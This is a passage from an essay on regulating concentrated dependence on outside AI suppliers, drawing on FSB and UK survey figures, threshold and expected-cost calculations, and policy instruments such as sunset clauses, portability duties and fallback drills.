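Outages are natural experiments because customers don't choose when a service fails. In a 2024 working paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in the variability of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites the paper as an early example of a useful method. The result suggests that enough investors were using ChatGPT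 to affect the market, but it doesn't show whether they could have replaced it within a day.

### What financial regulators track

The FSB, or Financial Stability Board, coordinates financial authorities internationally and has no power to bind them. Its October 2025 report proposed indicators for AI from outside suppliers, including these:

| What an authority wants to know | Examples of indicators |
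| --- | --- |
| How much firms use outside AI | Share of AI applications that outside companies supply; share that use pre-trained models |
| How much it matters to them | Registers of critical AI services; AI services named in recovery plans |
| How concentrated supply is | Number of critical services that rely on one provider or a closely connected group; market shares |
| How hard a provider is to replace | Switching costs and time to switch; cost and performance of rival services; number of competitors |
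| How far a failure would spread | Number of systemically important firms that use outside AI for critical operations |

The FSB had also asked its members what they already measured, and received 28 responses. Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Many counted how much AI came from outside companies, but the FSB found little evidence that anyone was assessing in depth how easily firms could replace it. Those counts measure dependence, but difficulty of replacement is the more important part of infrastructural power.

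The FSB suggests public rankings of AI models as one source for that missing part. These rankings can show that a good substitute exists at a similar price, but not whether a particular bank could switch to it. The report also sets no thresholds, so an authority that adopts its indicators still has to decide what result would call for action.

Britain has some of the best figures. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth joint survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. The 2026 figures below come from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

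| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that outside companies supply | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| The same share among "highly material" systems | no figure | 35% | 53% |
| The three largest providers' share of cloud relationships | no figure | about 75% | 79% |

Between 2024 and 2026, the share of firms' AI systems that came from outside providers rose by 6 percentage points. Among the systems that firms consider most important, it rose by 18 points. If these figures are right, firms are turning to outside providers mainly for their most important work. The regulators caution that different firms answered each survey and that the surveys' scope changed. In 2026, 196 firms took part, and 105 of them completed the full survey.

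Only 24 per cent of the firms said they understood their outside systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to an account of the survey by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The firms are still cautious about autonomy, however. Although 80 per cent of those that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, only 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy.

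Financial authorities have noticed the danger. In November 2026, the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026), a study in the same volume, examines the problem and, according to EconoTimes, calls for better data and stronger oversight of critical providers.

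In June the FSB proposed twelve "sound practices" for financial firms, but FSB (2026) says they are not meant to be an international standard. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that correcting what an AI agent has done "can be difficult or impossible for humans". If nothing more came of these warnings and the danger turned out to be real, a historian could easily find evidence that people had been warned.

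### Growth against delay

Dependence can keep growing while an authority investigates it. If it grows by a fraction *g* each year, it is (1 + *g*)^*t* times as large after *t* years and doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 30 per cent a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years.

The British cloud inquiry is close to this example. Spending was growing by nearly 30 per cent a year, and the inquiry group reported 22 months after Ofcom's referral. At exactly 30 per cent a year, the market would have grown by about 62 per cent in that time. The full delay, from the start of Ofcom's study to the CMA board's decision, was 41 months.

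| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after 22 months | Size after 41 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 2.1 times | 4.0 times |

Each new customer has to build something on the supplier's system, which makes a reversal harder. But a larger market does not always mean deeper dependence, because new customers may be easier to move than old ones.

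A threshold set at the danger level will therefore trigger action too late. If the danger level is *H*, dependence grows at an annual rate *g*, and the whole process takes *D* years, the threshold should be *H* / (1 + *g*)^*D*. Suppose a health ministry thinks that replacing a supplier of diagnostic AI would become impractical once half the country's hospitals relied on it. An inquiry would take 22 months and putting a remedy in place another 14, so *D* is three years. At 30 per cent annual growth, the threshold should be 50 / 2.2, or about 23 per cent of hospitals.

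Slow measurement lowers the threshold further. If the ministry surveys hospitals every two years, as British financial regulators have surveyed firms, the share could cross the threshold just after one survey and go unnoticed until the next. This could lengthen the delay by up to two years, which brings the threshold down to about 13 per cent. At that level, few people would believe there was a problem, and there might well not be one.

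If the ministry instead measured continuously and could act within a year, it could wait until 38 per cent of hospitals relied on the supplier, and it would have much better evidence by then. Speed is a partial answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because an authority that can act quickly has time to learn more before acting.

Growth rates are easy to mispredict, though. Outside companies supplied 17 per cent of British financial firms' AI systems in 2022 and 33 per cent in 2024. At the same growth rate, their share would have reached 64 per cent in 2026, but the survey found 39 per cent. No share can grow exponentially for long, because it can't pass 100 per cent.

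The same two figures can support different forecasts. EconoTimes reports that about 20 per cent of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, up about 6.5 points in a year. After another 22 months, the share would be 32 per cent if it kept rising by 6.5 points a year, or 41 per cent if it kept growing by 48 per cent a year. The review dates are the time to compare such forecasts with what happened and recalculate the thresholds.

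### Acting without being sure

When dependence crosses a threshold, someone must decide how to respond, but the crossing does not settle what they should do. They will rarely know whether the dependence will cause lasting harm. Let *p* be the probability that it will, *C* the burden of acting unnecessarily, and *L* the loss from failing to act when action was needed. *L* counts only the harm the action would have prevented, minus the burden of the action itself.

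Acting risks an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and waiting risks an expected loss of *pL*. Acting is therefore better when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a miss would do nine times as much harm as a needless intervention, it makes sense to intervene whenever the chance that intervention is needed exceeds 10 per cent. In the earlier invented example of fifty technology companies, 27 per cent of the companies that drew a warning became irreplaceable. An official who acted on every warning would have been wrong most of the time, but would still have done better than one who never acted if a miss did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a needless intervention.

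Suppose the health ministry puts the probability of lasting harm at 15 per cent. It could build a public alternative to the diagnostic supplier, or it could require two-year contracts and regular exports of hospitals' data in a common format.

| | Public alternative | Short contracts and data exports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost if it proves needless (*C*) | £60 million | £10 million |
| Loss it would prevent (*L*) | £240 million | £120 million |
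| Probability needed to justify it | 20% | 7.7% |
| Decision at 15% | Wait | Act |

The contract rules would prevent only half as much loss, but the ministry can drop them cheaply if the danger fades, so they are justified at a much lower probability. The rule shows only when an option is better than doing nothing, so if both options pass, the ministry still has to compare them. The public alternative becomes the better choice above a probability of about 29 per cent.

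Waiting can also make the contract rules more expensive. If their cost grew by 30 per cent a year as hospitals built more on the supplier's system, it would reach £22 million after three years. If the preventable loss stayed the same, the probability needed to justify the rules would then be 15.5 per cent. The rules could therefore stop being worth adopting even if the ministry had learned nothing new.

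The weak point is *L*, because nobody can measure the harm from a monopoly that doesn't exist yet. Someone who makes the imagined loss large enough can justify almost any action, and someone who opposes action can inflate *C* in the same way. It helps to settle the figures before the argument starts and to publish the range. If the answer changes within that range, the authority knows which figure it most needs to research.

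### Instruments that force a decision

A good rule helps only if someone is asked to make the decision. Legislators, regulators and customers can arrange this in several ways.

| Instrument | What prompts the decision | Who decides | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunset clause | A contract, permission or rule reaches its end date | The parties or the legislature | Renewal becomes routine |
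| Review triggered by size | A company reaches a set number of users or sales | A regulator | The wrong measure misses the company |
| Portability duty | A customer asks for its data | The customer | Data alone may not be enough to leave |
| Duty to report small deals | A large company agrees to buy or invest | A merger authority | Too many reports to read |
| Tested fallback | A scheduled drill fails | The customer | Costs money every year |

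The effect of a sunset clause depends on what expires if nobody acts. The condition on AOL's video messaging restrained the company, so its expiry would have freed AOL. Under the American limit on Google's default agreements, the agreements themselves expire, so a phone maker has to choose again each year. A sunset clause meant to prevent dependence should end the contract or permission that creates it. Even then, a customer with no workable alternative on the last day will renew.

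With size triggers, regulators need less foresight about when a problem will arise but more about what to count. The EU's thresholds counted users and so missed cloud computing. A trigger therefore works better if the regulator can also review companies that fall below it. Reaching the trigger should only start a review, so that a company that grew because its product was good can show that this is why.

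A legal duty to let customers take their data to another provider replaces one large decision with many small ones. It makes leaving easier for every customer, which also helps those who stay to bargain. Its value depends on whether the law counts things like an AI agent's memory as the customer's data.

Reporting a small deal takes little work. Under a reporting requirement, the five companies that the FTC studied would have filed only about five one-page notices a month between them, and officials could have seen the pattern as it formed without needing to investigate most of the deals. A requirement that included minority stakes would also cover investments like those that cloud companies have made in AI laboratories.

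Tested fallbacks are the only instrument in the table that a customer can adopt without anyone's permission. According to the law firm Linklaters, the FSB's draft practices for firms include adding AI scenarios to their tests and exercises, and managing concentration risk and business continuity when they buy AI from outside suppliers. The magazine Raconteur cites existing rules that could support such tests, including the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and Britain's regime for critical third parties.

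A fallback that works for one bank may fail if every bank needs it on the same day. Ten banks that rely on one AI provider might all name the same second provider, which may not have enough computers for all of them. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Testing whether fallbacks would work in such a disruption requires a joint drill, which a regulator would probably have to organise.

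The probability rule implies that reporting duties and drills should come first. They waste little if the danger never appears, and they produce the evidence needed before choosing stronger measures.

### How monitoring fails

An authority that tracked six indicators for twenty suppliers every quarter would take 480 readings a year. If 3 per cent of those crossed a threshold by chance, it would have about fourteen false alarms. Staff would soon learn to dismiss alarms, and would probably dismiss a real one too.

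The authority could reduce false alarms by requiring two indicators to cross their thresholds together. Suppose three of the six indicators measure dependence on a supplier, the other three measure how hard the supplier is to replace, and an alarm requires at least one of each to cross for the same supplier. If the errors are independent, false alarms fall from fourteen a year to fewer than one. The warning would come later, though, because the authority would have to wait for the slower indicator.

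People also change their behaviour once an indicator has consequences. A bank that wants to look less dependent can give 2 per cent of its work to a second provider and list both in the register. It could also relabel its systems. The FSB found that some firms disagree on whether a model they bought and then modified counts as an outside model or their own. Unannounced drills and figures on how much work each provider does are harder to game.

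Capture is a subtler problem, in which a regulator comes to see the market as the companies do. This can happen without corruption. If suppliers provide the figures, explain what they mean and employ most of the people who understand the technology, officials will tend to hear one side. The British survey relies on what firms report about themselves, and most of those firms rely on their suppliers' assurances. An authority can pay for some of its own measurements and let customers and competitors see and dispute the results.

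Thresholds can also be loosened gradually, without much notice. Shu and Wei describe how limits on AI systems could weaken in small steps that are each reasonable. An organisation first lets a system make recommendations, then carry out low-risk actions, then use more tools, then handle exceptions. The tax office might raise its limit from 40 to 50 per cent of letters because the model has improved, and then to 65 per cent because staff have left. Revising a threshold is sometimes right, but the change should be approved by somebody other than the person who has to respond when the threshold is crossed, and the office should keep publishing the result under the old threshold.

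Finally, an official can respond to every alarm by ordering another study. The routine should treat this as a decision not to act for now, and require the official to give written reasons and set a date for the next decision.

### Whether early rules protect incumbents

The most serious objection to acting early is that rules can strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain. Compliance has fixed costs. If a rule costs every AI supplier £2 million a year, a start-up with £10 million in revenue loses 20 per cent of it, while a company with £10 billion loses 0.02 per cent. Incumbents can also send more people to the meetings where officials write the rules.

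Applying a rule only to companies above a certain size, as the FCC did with telephone companies in 1971, removes most of that burden from start-ups. But a growing challenger may limit its growth to stay below the threshold. Phasing in the duties as a company grows would reduce this effect but make the rule more complicated.

Portability rules also carry a risk if officials choose a data format while a technology is young, because the format may suit today's leading product and make a better design harder to sell. A duty to provide the data in some documented format is safer, though it leaves the recipient with more conversion work.

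Deal reporting could hurt start-ups too, because many investors fund them in the hope of selling to a large company. A notice alone should do little harm, but if notices regularly led to long investigations, investors might put less money into the start-ups the rule was supposed to help.

Official oversight can attract customers. A bank might reasonably prefer a supervised provider to an unknown, unsupervised one, even though regulators supervise the first because too many banks already rely on it. Fallback drills avoid this problem better than most rules do, because they place the work on the customer and give a smaller supplier a chance to demonstrate its product to an organisation that might otherwise never try it.
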